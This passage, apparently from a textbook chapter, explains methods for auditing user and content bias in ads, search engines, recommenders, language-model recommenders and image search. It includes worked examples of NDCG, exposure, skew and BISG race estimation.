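An AdFisher experiment also tested whether browsing history alone could change the ads. Half the browsers visited 100 websites about disability, while the rest visited none. A classifier could tell the two groups apart 75 per cent of the time. The strongest clues were ads titled "Mobility Lifter" and "Standing Wheelchairs", which appeared 1,076 times in the first group and never in the second. These ads might be useful to a disabled person, but they also show that a platform can treat people differently based on a protected attribute they have never stated.

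In a similar experiment, browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse received 3,309 ads for a rehabilitation centre, and the other browsers received none. Google's settings page still listed no interests for any of them, so a user could not have used it to find out why the ads appeared. This result, unlike the one on sex, held up when the researchers repeated the experiment in July and on the *Guardian*'s website. The browsers had visited the centre's own site, among others, so the centre may simply have been advertising to past visitors.

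Datta and colleagues point out that an experiment with simulated users can show that an effect exists but cannot prove that there is none. A platform may treat simulated users differently from real ones, or react only to signals that the auditor didn't vary.

### How well the results serve each group

Measuring quality requires some evidence of what each person wanted. For recommenders, researchers usually hide part of a user's history, let the system make recommendations from the rest, and check how highly it ranks the hidden items.

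A common score for this is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Each item the user wanted adds 1/log₂(position + 1) to a sum, so it counts fully in first place and less further down. NDCG is that sum divided by the highest sum any ordering could achieve. Suppose a user has two hidden films and the system puts them first and third. The sum is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the best possible sum is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, and NDCG is 0.92. If the films were fourth and fifth, NDCG would be 0.50. The gap in quality between two groups is the difference between their average scores.

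Vassøy and Langseth explain that equal opportunity requires the same rate of correct positive predictions in each group. For a recommender, this means that an item the user wants is equally likely to reach the list whichever group the user belongs to. They warn that such rates depend heavily on the fixed length of the list and on how many items each user wants. A list of ten can include all the hidden films of a user who has five, but at most a fifth of those of a user who has fifty. If women in a data set have shorter histories than men, this alone can produce a gap between the two groups. NDCG partly corrects for this by comparing each list with the best one possible for that user.

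Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, compared recommendation quality between users of different ages and sexes on two data sets. They found demographic differences on both. Quality rose with group size only in some cases, even though the system has more data about larger groups.

*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2022) repeated the study with a different recommender, a standard form of matrix factorisation. The researchers used MovieLens-1M and the listening records of 358,868 users of the music site Last.fm, 67 per cent of whom said they were male and 24 per cent female. They hid a fifth of each test user's items and generated 1,000 recommendations per person.

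NDCG was higher for men than for women on both data sets. It was also higher for people from countries with many users in the Last.fm data, but it did not rise steadily with a country's wealth. When the researchers divided listeners into age groups of roughly equal size, NDCG fell steadily with age. This trend was not visible with the 2018 study's age brackets, some of which contained very few people.

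On Last.fm, the difference between the sexes was statistically significant for NDCG but not for two other scores, which give more weight to the top of the list. Each person received 1,000 recommendations, so part of the NDCG gap may come from positions that few listeners would reach. The gap may also be small, because even very small differences can be statistically significant in a sample of thousands of people.

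To look for causes, Neophytou and colleagues trained a model to predict each user's NDCG from age, sex, country, amount of use and the popularity of their favourite items. As a check, they included the last digit of the user's ID, which should be irrelevant. Amount of use was the best predictor, followed by the popularity of the user's favourites. Age was the best predictor among the demographic traits.

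How much people used Last.fm differed by age and sex. When the researchers divided listeners into seven levels of use, 24 per cent of those aged 34 and over were in the lowest level, compared with 11 per cent of those aged 18 and under. The highest level contained 16 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women. Part of the gap between the sexes may therefore arise because the system has more data about the average man.

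A gap in recommendation quality between men and women is not fair just because one group uses the service less. Poor recommendations may be why some people use it less, which leaves the system with less data about them and makes its recommendations worse still. An analyst who compared only men and women with the same amount of use would miss this effect.

The results of both studies also depend on who is in their data. Ungruh (2025) notes that only 4 per cent of users in MovieLens-1M and 8 per cent in another Last.fm data set are under 18. An average over all users could therefore hide very poor recommendations for children.

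### Why clicks can mislead

Search companies rarely know what a user wanted, so they estimate satisfaction from behaviour. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) used internal data from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The data covered 32 million page views by 4 million American users over two weeks in February 2016, and included the age and sex that users had given when they registered.

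A study of Bing compared users on four measures: how many results a user clicked, how many of those clicks led to a visit of more than 30 seconds, how often the user rephrased the query, and a combined estimate of success and effort. Men and women scored about the same. Older users scored better than younger ones on all four measures, which might suggest that Bing served younger users less well.

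But the two age groups searched for different things. Navigational queries, in which someone types the name of a website to get to it, were more common among older users (30 per cent) than younger ones (13 per cent). Younger users entered rare queries more often, and these are harder to answer. Suppose those percentages are shares of each group's queries, and that in both groups navigational queries succeed 90 per cent of the time and all others 60 per cent. Older users would then succeed 69 per cent of the time and younger users 64 per cent, even though the search engine answers each type of query equally well for both.

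The same behaviour can also mean different things for different users. If older people read more slowly, they will more often spend 30 seconds on a useless page, and the search engine will count those visits as successes. Overall averages can also hide failures. If a search engine handles questions about retirement badly and most of its users are in their twenties, its average will barely reflect the problem.

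To compare the groups more fairly, Mehrotra and colleagues kept only navigational queries that every group had entered at least ten times. They also required that users had seen the same results and had ended with a successful click on the same one. This left 1.2 million page views. The differences between age groups were much smaller in this subset, and men and women still scored about the same.

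Matching this closely makes the comparison more reliable but narrower. The remaining queries were mostly popular and easy. Every remaining search had succeeded, so the comparison could not show whether one group gave up more often. It also included only cases where both groups saw the same page, so it could not measure any harm from showing them different pages.

The researchers therefore tried two broader methods. The first was a statistical model that accounted for each query's topic and difficulty. The second compared pairs of people from different groups who had entered the same query, and counted only differences in behaviour so large that they probably reflected a real difference in satisfaction. Both methods showed a slight advantage for older users. In the second, the probability that the older person in a pair was more satisfied was close to 50 per cent.

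Mehrotra and colleagues found the same slight advantage when they applied the second method to a competing search engine, using clicks recorded by a market research firm. Since two companies had developed the search engines independently, the researchers thought a difference in behavior between the groups was a more likely explanation than both search engines serving younger users worse.

Equal scores can be misleading too. Neophytou and colleagues describe how people who are badly dissatisfied with a search engine may keep using it only for very easy queries. Those queries succeed, which raises the group's measured satisfaction. People who have left the service don't appear in the data.

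### When the two answers disagree

Suppose 80 of a music service's 100 listeners like only current hits and the other 20 like only jazz. The table compares three ways to recommend ten songs to each listener.

| Recommendations | Overlap between the groups' lists | Songs liked by a hits fan | Songs liked by a jazz fan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same 8 hits and 2 jazz songs | 1 | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |
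| Everyone gets the same 10 hits | 1 | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Each group gets 10 songs of its own kind | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |

If most jazz fans are older, a test that compares lists by age will show no user bias in the first two cases and a great deal in the third. A test that compares quality will show the opposite. A service that had to give everyone the same list would maximize average quality by choosing the second option, which is the worst for jazz fans.

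In music, a difference in quality is usually the more serious problem. For jobs, housing and credit, a difference in the lists can be serious even if every group seems satisfied. A job site might learn from past clicks to show women lower-paid jobs, and women might then click on those jobs as often as men click on theirs. Quality scores that use clicks as evidence of what each person wanted would then be equal. Women can't click on better-paid jobs they were never shown, so an auditor would also need to compare the salaries in the two sets of results.

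### Language models as recommenders

Chatbots can also recommend films, music or jobs. They are easy to audit with matched requests because a researcher can change one word and keep the rest the same. *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of this kind called FaiRLLM. In the neutral request, the user is a fan of a certain singer or film director and asks for 20 titles. The other versions add a trait, for example by changing "a fan" to "a female fan". The researchers used 500 singers, 500 directors and eight attributes, including race, religion, sex, age and country. They set ChatGPT to choose the most likely next word every time to reduce random variation between answers.

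For each group, they measured how similar the recommendations were to those for the neutral request. They used three similarity measures: the Jaccard index and two others that also took account of order. They then calculated the sensitive-to-neutral similarity range, which is the difference between the most and least similar groups. If the lists for "male" fans have an average similarity of 0.60 to the neutral lists and those for "female" fans 0.45, the range is 0.15. They also calculated the standard deviation of the groups' similarities, which would be 0.075 in this example. Both the range and the standard deviation are zero when all groups are equally close to the neutral list.

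Zhang and colleagues use a neutral list because many people don't tell a chatbot their race or sex. If the default recommendations resemble those for men more than those for women, a woman who doesn't mention her sex may get recommendations meant for someone else. They found that ChatGPT was unfair in this sense for several of the attributes.

However, the range can miss large differences between groups. Suppose the neutral list has 20 songs, the "male" list keeps the first ten and adds ten new ones, and the "female" list keeps the last ten and adds ten different new ones. Each has a Jaccard index of 10 / 30 = 0.33 with the neutral list, so the range is zero even though the male and female lists share no songs. Detecting user bias in the 2017 sense requires comparing the groups' lists directly.

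FaiRLLM also doesn't test whether anyone would like the recommendations, since the fans are invented. Newer tests use real people's histories, so researchers can check the recommendations against other items each person chose. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, for example, gives four open models a user's history with and without three sensitive attributes.

Researchers now also test for bias based on traits that a request only implies. Someone looking for a job is unlikely to state their sex, but may write in a way that reveals it. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) uses pronouns and social roles as clues and compares the recommendations with those for a neutral request. It also tests whether instructing a model to avoid bias helps. In some cases, the model over-adjusted and changed its recommendations because of the sex it had inferred from a pronoun, so an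 instruction to ignore sex can introduce a new difference between men and women.

Telling a model about a user's personality can also widen the differences between what it recommends to different demographic groups. *PerFairX* (2025) compared film recommendations from ChatGPT and DeepSeek with and without information about traits such as introversion and agreeableness. Without this information, the models mostly suggested popular films to everyone. Adding it made each list more varied and a better match for the user's personality, but the models did worse on two measures of fairness between demographic groups. As with the music service, the differences alone don't show whether anyone was worse off.

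Background noise is a problem here too. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same request may give a different one if a single word changes, so adding "female" could alter a list simply because the wording changed. An auditor can check this by adding an irrelevant word, such as "keen", and measuring how much the list changes. Kliman-Silver and colleagues did something similar when they compared two identical searches.

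Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, tried to reduce this noise before measuring bias. They trained a language model on MovieLens-1M and restricted it to films in that catalogue, so that every answer contained ten real titles. They also trained it on varied versions of the requests, which made its answers more consistent. They then measured how much the recommendations changed when a request mentioned the user's sex or age but the viewing history stayed the same. Separately, they measured how well neutral requests worked for each group.

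One way to reduce the differences might be to balance the number of training examples from each group. In tests, balancing by age narrowed some of the gaps in quality and left overall quality almost unchanged. Balancing by sex made the recommendations worse without improving any of the measures of bias between men and women. So giving a smaller group more weight in the training data does not reliably help it.

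The other change was to add training examples with information about the films. This narrowed the gaps in quality between the sexes and between age groups, and reduced the similarity range for sex. Its effect on the other measures depended on the attribute. Goksu and colleagues treat a change in the recommendations as a warning sign, not proof of discrimination, because a list that changes when a user mentions her sex may suit her better, worse or equally well.

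## Measuring content bias

To measure content bias, researchers choose a reference distribution, label each result and compare the mix that people see with the reference.

### Choosing the reference

Suppose someone searches for pictures of architects, and 30 of the first 100 images show women. The table compares these results with five possible references, using invented numbers.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Verdict on the page |
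|---|---|---|
| All images that match the query | 24% | 6 points too many women |
| Matching images that raters judge relevant | 30% | No bias |
| Another search engine's first 100 images | 35% | 5 points too few |
| Working architects | 38% | 8 points too few |
| Equal split | 50% | 20 points too few |

These verdicts are compatible because each is based on a different reference. Comparing the page with all matching images shows whether the ranking changed the gender mix. Here the ranking slightly raised women's share, but it is still lower than their share of the profession because most pictures of architects online show men.

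Counting only relevant images requires judging which images are relevant, and platforms usually estimate relevance from people's choices. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, describe a job site where 78 to 80 per cent of employers consider each of three male applicants relevant, compared with 75 to 77 per cent for each of three women. They point out that bias against women among 3 per cent of employers might explain the whole difference. A reference based on these scores would include that bias as if it were a difference in merit.

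Real-world shares are a suitable baseline when people treat the results as a sample. Singh and Joachims suggest that someone who searches for "CEO" may assume the pictures show roughly the true proportion of female executives. The researcher must still pick a country, since a job that mostly women do in Finland may be evenly split elsewhere. Using an equal split as the baseline compares the results with a goal, and using another search engine's results shows only which of the two leans further.

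*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, a 2019 paper by Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi at LinkedIn, uses a "desired distribution" that can come from a population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment.

Measuring content bias in a recommender also requires choosing whether to count items or their use. Vaez Barenji and Farzi (2023), in *Managing multi-facet bias in collaborative filtering recommender systems*, define one target as each continent's share of the catalogue and another as its share of all ratings. If European films make up 30 per cent of a catalogue but receive 10 per cent of the ratings, a service that gives them 20 per cent of its recommendations is 10 points below the first target and 10 points above the second.

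The choice of reference also matters when a platform ranks its own services, as in the European case against Google. Suppose eight of the ten videos a search engine lists are on a site it owns. If that site hosts 80 per cent of the relevant videos, the list matches the reference. But a platform that scores relevance itself could raise its own site's scores, and a comparison based on those scores would not reveal the bias. Outside raters or a rival search engine would provide a more independent reference.

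### Labels and their errors

Labelling mistakes can hide bias or create the appearance of it. Suppose women appear in 20 of 100 images, and a labeller correctly identifies 90 per cent of the women and 90 per cent of the men. The labeller counts 18 of the women and mistakes 8 of the 80 men for women, so the measured share is 26 per cent. The measured shortfall from an equal split is therefore 24 percentage points, when the true shortfall is 30.

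Unequal error rates can make a balanced page look biased. If the labeller correctly labels 80 per cent of women and 95 per cent of men, and labels the rest as the other gender, a page with 50 of each will appear to be 42.5 per cent women.

Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates. Let a be the share of women and b the share of men whom the labeller identifies correctly. If the true share of women is s, the measured share is

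m = a·s + (1 − b)(1 − s),

and so

s = (m + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

In the first example, this gives (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.20, the true share. The formula also shows that comparing two sets of results is more reliable than measuring either one alone. If the labeller's error rates are the same for both sets, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by a + b − 1, so it is too small but has the right sign as long as the labeller does better than chance.

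Image studies use both people and software to label the sex of those pictured. Pew Research Center (2018) used a machine vision program to label men and women in more than 10,000 Google images for 105 occupations. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, had three people label each face and used the majority's answer. All three agreed on 91 per cent of the images. Women appeared more under-represented when the researchers used a deep learning program instead. Both methods record the sex a person appears to be, which may differ from how that person identifies.

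### Matching items and ranking

A search for a politician may return mostly hostile posts either because the ranking favours them or because most posts about that politician are hostile. In *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017), Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues separated these two sources of bias for political searches on Twitter, now X.

Their method gives each tweet a score between −1 (Republican) and +1 (Democratic). Input bias is the average score of all tweets that match the query. Output bias takes account of order. If B(k) is the average score of the first k results, then for a list of r results

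output bias = [B(1) + B(2) + … + B(r)] / r

ranking bias = output bias − input bias.

Suppose only four tweets match a query, two from each side, so input bias is 0. If the two Democratic tweets come first, the running averages are 1, 1, 0.33 and 0, and output bias is 0.58. The reverse order gives −0.58, and in both cases the ranking produces all of the bias.

Kulshrestha and colleagues studied 25 queries during a week in December 2015 when each party's presidential candidates held a debate. They saved the top 20 results every ten minutes and collected more than 8.2 million matching tweets. To keep personalisation out of the results, they searched without logging in and always from the same network. The table shows the average bias for some of the queries.

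| Query | All matching tweets | Top results | Added by ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.40 |
| republican debate | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| rep debate | 0.40 | 0.31 | −0.09 |

Most of the Democratic lean in the results for Sanders was already present in the matching tweets. For Bush, the ranking turned a slight Democratic lean into a Republican one. Two ways of phrasing the same search gave noticeably different results, so a study with only a few queries could easily mislead.

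The ranking bias may reflect the popularity of tweets rather than a political preference on Twitter's part. When the researchers sorted the tweets only by number of retweets, the ranking bias for Bush was −0.46, close to the −0.40 of Twitter's own ranking. Popularity explained much of the pattern for other candidates too. Whether results appear biased also depends on the reference used. A random sample of Twitter users had an average score of 0.25, so the results for Clinton leaned Democratic compared with an even split, but not compared with the site's users.

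The labels are a bigger concern. Kulshrestha and colleagues scored each tweet by its author's politics, which they inferred from the accounts the author followed. This method classified 98 per cent of Republican senators correctly but only 86 per cent of Democratic ones. An author's politics also don't reveal what a tweet says. In a random sample of tweets about Trump by Democratic-leaning users, all criticised or mocked him, but a Democrat's tweet about Sanders may well praise him. When raters judged 881 tweets by content, their labels matched the authors' politics well only for strongly partisan tweets, about 28 per cent of the total.

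### Political feeds

Feeds are harder to audit because they have no query, and so no obvious set of matching items. An auditor can start with new accounts that follow nobody and compare the political posts they receive with a reference. This measures only content bias. To measure user bias as well, the auditor needs accounts with different politics.

Suppose Democratic posts make up 90 per cent of the political posts in the ranked feeds of accounts that follow Democrats, and 40 per cent for accounts that follow Republicans. This 50-point gap reflects both the platform's choices and users' choices about whom to follow. Suppose also that the same accounts' chronological feeds, which list the newest posts from the people they follow, are 85 and 25 per cent Democratic. Ranking has then raised the Democratic share by 5 points for the first group and 15 for the second. It has narrowed the gap from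 60 points to 50 but moved both groups' feeds towards the Democrats, a shift that an audit reporting only the gap would miss.

This comparison could work on X, which offers posts from accounts the user follows, but it would help less on TikTok, where the main feed relies heavily on videos from people the user doesn't follow. There, an auditor could train pairs of accounts, one on Democratic videos and the other on the same number of Republican videos, and check whether each side receives the same share of videos it agrees with. If Republican accounts get 70 per cent and Democratic accounts 60 per cent, personalisation works differently for the two sides. The cause might still be the supply of videos or how other viewers respond to them.

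### Exposure

Exposure weights each place in the ranking by the attention it is likely to get, whereas a simple share of the top ten counts every place equally. The most common weight is the NDCG discount, 1 / log₂(position + 1), which gives first place 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.50 and tenth place 0.29.

Suppose a list has men in places 1 to 5 and women in places 6 to 10. The men's weights add up to 2.95 and the women's to 1.60. Women are half the list but get 35 per cent of the exposure (1.60 / 4.54).

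That figure depends on how far down the results researchers assume people read. If readers have an 80 per cent chance of continuing from each result to the next, the women get 25 per cent of the exposure. If the chance is 50 per cent, they get only 3 per cent. Ideally, researchers would estimate the weights from data on how people use the platform, but outsiders rarely have it.

To compare groups, Singh and Joachims divide each group's total exposure by its number of members. In their job example, sorting the six applicants by relevance puts the three men first. The men's average exposure is then 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, which is 45 per cent lower, although the women's average relevance is only 4 per cent lower. When each group's exposure is divided by its relevance, the women still get 43 per cent less than the men.

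The *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020), from a research competition in academic search, uses shares instead, subtracting a group's share of relevance from its share of exposure. The women in the job example have 49 per cent of the relevance and 35.5 per cent of the exposure, so they are 13.5 percentage points short.

No single ranking can give two equally good candidates the same exposure, because one of them has to come first. A platform can fix this by swapping them in half the searches, which gives each an average weight of 0.82. An auditor who saved only one results page would wrongly conclude that the platform favoured one of them, so auditors need to average exposure over many searches.

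### Skew, and when measures disagree

For its recruiting search, LinkedIn used a measure called skew. For the first k results,

skew = ln(group's share of the results / group's desired share).

Geyik and colleagues give an example in which men make up 40 per cent of qualified candidates but only 20 of the top 100 results. The men's skew is ln(0.2 / 0.4) = −0.69, and the women's is ln(0.8 / 0.6) = 0.29. A skew of zero means a group has its desired share. Because the measure is logarithmic, halving a group's share lowers its skew by as much as doubling the share raises it.

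Skew depends on where one cuts off the list. Geyik and colleagues therefore also measured how far the mix departs from the desired one at every position, giving more weight to early positions. This gives one number for the whole list, but it doesn't show which group is disadvantaged. If the desired mix is half men and half women, a list with all the men first scores the same as a list with all the women first.

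The next table shows how measures can disagree. Each list has five women and five men, and the reference is an equal split.

| Places held by women | Women in top ten | Women in top five | Skew for women in top five | Women's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 50% | 0% | Undefined | 35% |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 50% | 40% | −0.22 | 45% |
| 1, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 50% | 20% | −0.92 | 49% |

The top ten is balanced in every case. The last list is much worse than the alternating one by skew in the top five, but better by exposure, because one woman in first place makes up for four near the bottom. Her placement does not help the other four, though. An employer who interviews the top five would also meet only one woman, so skew is the better measure in that case.

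The same conflicts arise in real data. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, applied several measures to book recommenders and academic search engines. The measures often ranked the systems' fairness differently, and those that agreed on one data set often disagreed on another. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, checked eleven measures against thirteen desirable properties, such as showing which group is disadvantaged, and found that most had only a few.

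Ratios are especially unreliable because they are infinite or undefined when a page has no items from the group in the denominator. One such page can make an average over thousands of searches meaningless. Some measures compare exposure with the platform's own estimates of relevance. This removes the need for outside judgements of relevance, but it can't detect bias in the platform's estimates.

### Men and women in image search

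Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, compared Google's image results for 45 occupations with the share of women in each. Women appeared in 11 per cent of the top 100 results for "CEO", although 27 per cent of American chief executives were women (Langston, 2015). Across all 45 occupations, women were only slightly under-represented on average, so the CEO figure is not typical. The searches date from July 2013 (University of Washington, 2015).

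Guilbeault and colleagues used a much larger sample. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "neighbour", using new accounts with no search history. They scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men).

For the 685 occupations that could be matched to American labour statistics, the average was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the workforce, equivalent to 42.5 and 46 per cent women. The average gap is small, but it counts every occupation equally, and occupations whose images show too many women offset those whose images show too few.

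Across 2,986 categories, which also include roles such as "friend", the images averaged 0.14, which is 0.025 more male than people's answers when asked which sex they expected in each category. So the images lean clearly towards men compared with an equal split, less so compared with the workforce, and only slightly compared with public opinion.

Guilbeault and colleagues also compared the images with news articles, using how often each category appeared near words such as "she" or "he". The articles averaged only 0.03. This comparison is less direct because the article score measures word association rather than a share of people, and the researchers had to rescale it to the same range. They report that other ways of rescaling gave similar results.

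To test whether such images affect beliefs, they asked 423 Americans to search Google for occupations, some using images and others using news text, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Afterwards, those who had searched for images associated the occupations more strongly with one sex, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who had searched for text did not differ from the control group. The average effect is small, but it was larger for some occupations. The rating for "model" was −0.32 among people who had searched for text and −0.62 among those who had searched for images.

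A page can show the right share of women and still misrepresent them. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites. Women looked younger than men across occupations, although American census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. The gap was widest for high-status, well-paid jobs. *Representativeness and face-ism* describes how pictures of men tend to focus on the face, while pictures of women tend to show more of the body, a subtler difference.

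Google's results also under-represented women in politics. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) found that women made up about 39 per cent of the people shown in image searches for candidates before the 2023 Swiss federal elections. Even searches for female candidates returned as many men as women. The share of women on a party's official list correlated only weakly (0.12) with their share of the images.

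These studies mainly measure content bias, since they don't compare searchers from different groups. Guilbeault and colleagues got similar results from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto. *Invisible in Search? (2025)* covers 35 locations, with 4,381 image results for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims". The researchers searched in each country's languages, so a difference between two countries could come from the query's language as well as the searcher's location.

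### AI-generated images and answers

An auditor has to compare an image generator's output with real-world shares, an equal split or another generator's output. There is no set of matching items to compare it with, because the generator doesn't rank existing pictures. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared two generators, Ideogram and OpenAI's DALL·E 3, with Finnish employment statistics. The table shows how often each generator depicted a woman.

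| Women's share of the occupation in Finland | Ideogram | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98% | 47% |
| Majority women | 65% | 9% |
| Balanced | 48% | 3% |
| Majority men | 35% | 0% |
| Under 10% | 8% | 2% |

Ideogram matched the statistics in every group of occupations. DALL·E 3, from 2023, depicted men in most images even for jobs held almost entirely by women. The contrast suggests that image generators can avoid such a strong skew.

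Midjourney, another generator, depicted a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the request named just the occupation, according to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). Women make up 47.1 per cent of employed Americans, but that is an imperfect benchmark here because a generator that draws one person per occupation and always picks the more common sex will show a man for any job that is 60 per cent male. Stereotypes did play a part. Labour statistics cover eight of the 11 occupations depicted with a woman, and women's share was above 47.1 per cent in seven of those eight.

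AI-written search answers pose a similar problem, but many cite web pages, which an auditor can label and compare with the ordinary results for the same query. This comparison would miss bias in an answer that cites both sides equally but gives one of them most of the text, so the auditor also needs to label the answer's claims.

### Authors and artists

Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika cite a study of 330,000 users of a music service, in which 25 per cent of the music played was by women. If 25 per cent of the music the service recommended were also by women, its recommendations would match past listening but fall 25 percentage points short of an equal split. Past listening is also a questionable reference if earlier recommendations influenced it.

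Raj and Ekstrand tested four recommenders on 5,000 readers, using book data from the reading site GoodReads. They compared the results both with authors' shares in the data and with equal exposure. Women were the labelled authors of about 191,000 of the 2.36 million books, or 8 per cent, though the sex of some authors was unknown. A recommender that gave women 20 per cent of the exposure would therefore exceed their share in the data but fall far short of equal exposure.

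### Where recommended items come from

A supplier's location can be a proxy for ethnicity, nationality or language, just as a user's can. A marketplace that ranks sellers by past sales might place those from a poor district lower even if it has no data on their race. In the academic search data that Raj and Ekstrand used, papers are grouped by the economic development of their authors' countries to check whether researchers from poorer countries get less exposure.

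In *Enhancing recommender systems with provider fairness through preference distribution awareness*, Gómez, Contreras and colleagues (2025) studied the geographic origin of online courses, using 544,833 ratings of 11,454 courses. They inferred each teacher's continent from a time zone. The table compares three continents' shares of the ratings with their shares of the recommendations from four standard methods. Two of the methods, BPRMF and SVD++, are forms of matrix factorisation, and the other two rely on similar users or similar items.

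| Origin of course | Ratings | BPRMF | SVD++ | Similar users | Similar items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 59.5% | 99.2% | 57.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| Europe | 18.1% | 0.1% | 18.9% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| South America | 4.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 4.8% |

BPRMF recommended almost only North American courses, while the other three methods stayed close to the ratings. All four learned from the same data, so the data alone can't explain the difference. On a set of book ratings, BPRMF again recommended almost only North American items. By contrast, recommending similar items raised the share of European books from 6 to 10 per cent.

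These figures measure how often courses appear, regardless of position, relative to past ratings. They also show how bias against suppliers can harm particular users. South American learners had given 43 per cent of their ratings to South American courses, but BPRMF recommended virtually none of those courses to them.

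## Measuring bias when protected attributes are not recorded

To compare the results that Black and white users get, an auditor has to know each user's race. Auditors and platforms often lack this information. American lenders are generally not allowed to collect an applicant's race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, though they may for mortgages (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). Health plans don't know the race of most of their members, partly because people fear discrimination if they state it.

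Auditors can estimate race from other data or assemble an audience of people who have stated their race elsewhere, such as when they registered to vote.

### Estimating race from surname and address

The best-known method of estimation is BISG, short for Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It uses census data on the racial make-up of people with each surname and on where people of each race live. For each race, one multiplies the share of people with the surname who are of that race by the share of that race who live in the person's area. Dividing by the sum of these products over all races gives the estimate:

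P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / sum of P(race | surname) × P(area | race) over all races.

In the invented city from earlier sections, 53.3 per cent of group A and 5.7 per cent of everyone else live in one segregated neighbourhood. Suppose half of the people with a given surname belong to group A. For a resident of the neighbourhood with that surname, the product is 0.5 × 0.533 = 0.267 for group A and 0.5 × 0.057 = 0.029 for everyone else. The estimated chance that the resident belongs to group A is 0.267 / (0.267 + 0.029), or 90 per cent. The table also gives the results for two other surnames.

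| Share of people with the surname who belong to A | Estimate inside the neighbourhood | Estimate outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 33% |
| 30% | 80% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 51% | 5% |

The second surname is as common in A as in the rest of the city, so it adds no information beyond the neighbourhood. The third is rare in A, but someone who has it and lives in the neighbourhood is still slightly more likely than not to belong to A.

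The formula is correct only if surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, and they often are related. For example, Asian Americans with Vietnamese surnames tend to live in different places from those with Indian surnames.

BISG identifies race more accurately than surname or location alone, but it makes more errors for some groups than for others. The errors depend largely on where people live, and members of a minority who live among the majority are the hardest to identify. In the invented city, guessing from the neighbourhood alone missed 47 per cent of A but mislabelled only 6 per cent of everyone else.

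American regulators used BISG in a case against Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers, which ended in a $98 million settlement. A congressional committee called the method "junk science". Studies of mortgages, for which lenders do record race, had also found that using estimated race made racial gaps look larger than they were.

### Hard labels and weighted estimates

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explained this exaggeration in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. Auditors had usually turned each probability into a hard label, so that anyone with, say, more than a 50 per cent chance of being Black counted as Black. Chen and colleagues proposed a weighted estimate instead. Someone with an 80 per cent chance of belonging to A counts as 0.8 of a member and 0.2 of a non-member. If qᵢ is person i's chance of belonging to A, and yᵢ is 1 if that person got a loan and 0 otherwise, then

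estimated approval rate for A = sum of qᵢyᵢ / sum of qᵢ.

The example from Chen and colleagues has two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 30 members of A and 70 other people, and the poorer one has 70 members of A and 30 others. The auditor knows only where each applicant lives, so hard labels assign everyone in the poorer neighbourhood to A and no one in the richer one. The gap in the table is the approval rate of other people minus that of A, in percentage points. The first two policies come from Chen and colleagues, and the last two are other policies applied to the same neighbourhoods.

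| Lender's policy | True gap | Hard labels | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the richer area and nobody in the poorer one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Richer area: approve 80% of A, 70% of others. Poorer area: 30% and 20% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Richer area: approve 70% of A, 80% of others. Poorer area: 20% and 30% | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| Approve nobody in A and everyone else | 100 | 40 | 16 |

Under the first policy, hard labels more than double the measured gap. The 30 members of A in the richer area all get loans, but the auditor counts them as non-members. The 30 non-members in the poorer area are all rejected, and the auditor counts them as members. The auditor therefore in effect reports the gap between the two areas as a gap between two races.

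The weighted estimate is exactly right in that case because race makes no difference between neighbours. It goes wrong when race still affects the outcome among people in the same area. For each group, the error in the estimated rate is

−(average covariance of membership and outcome within areas) / (group's share of the population).

The covariance is positive if members of the group do better than their neighbours and negative if they do worse. The weighted estimate therefore exaggerates A's disadvantage if the lender favours A over its neighbours, as in the second policy, and understates it if the lender favours the neighbours. Under the fourth policy, which is outright racial discrimination, the weighted estimate of the gap is only 16 points, when the true gap is 100.

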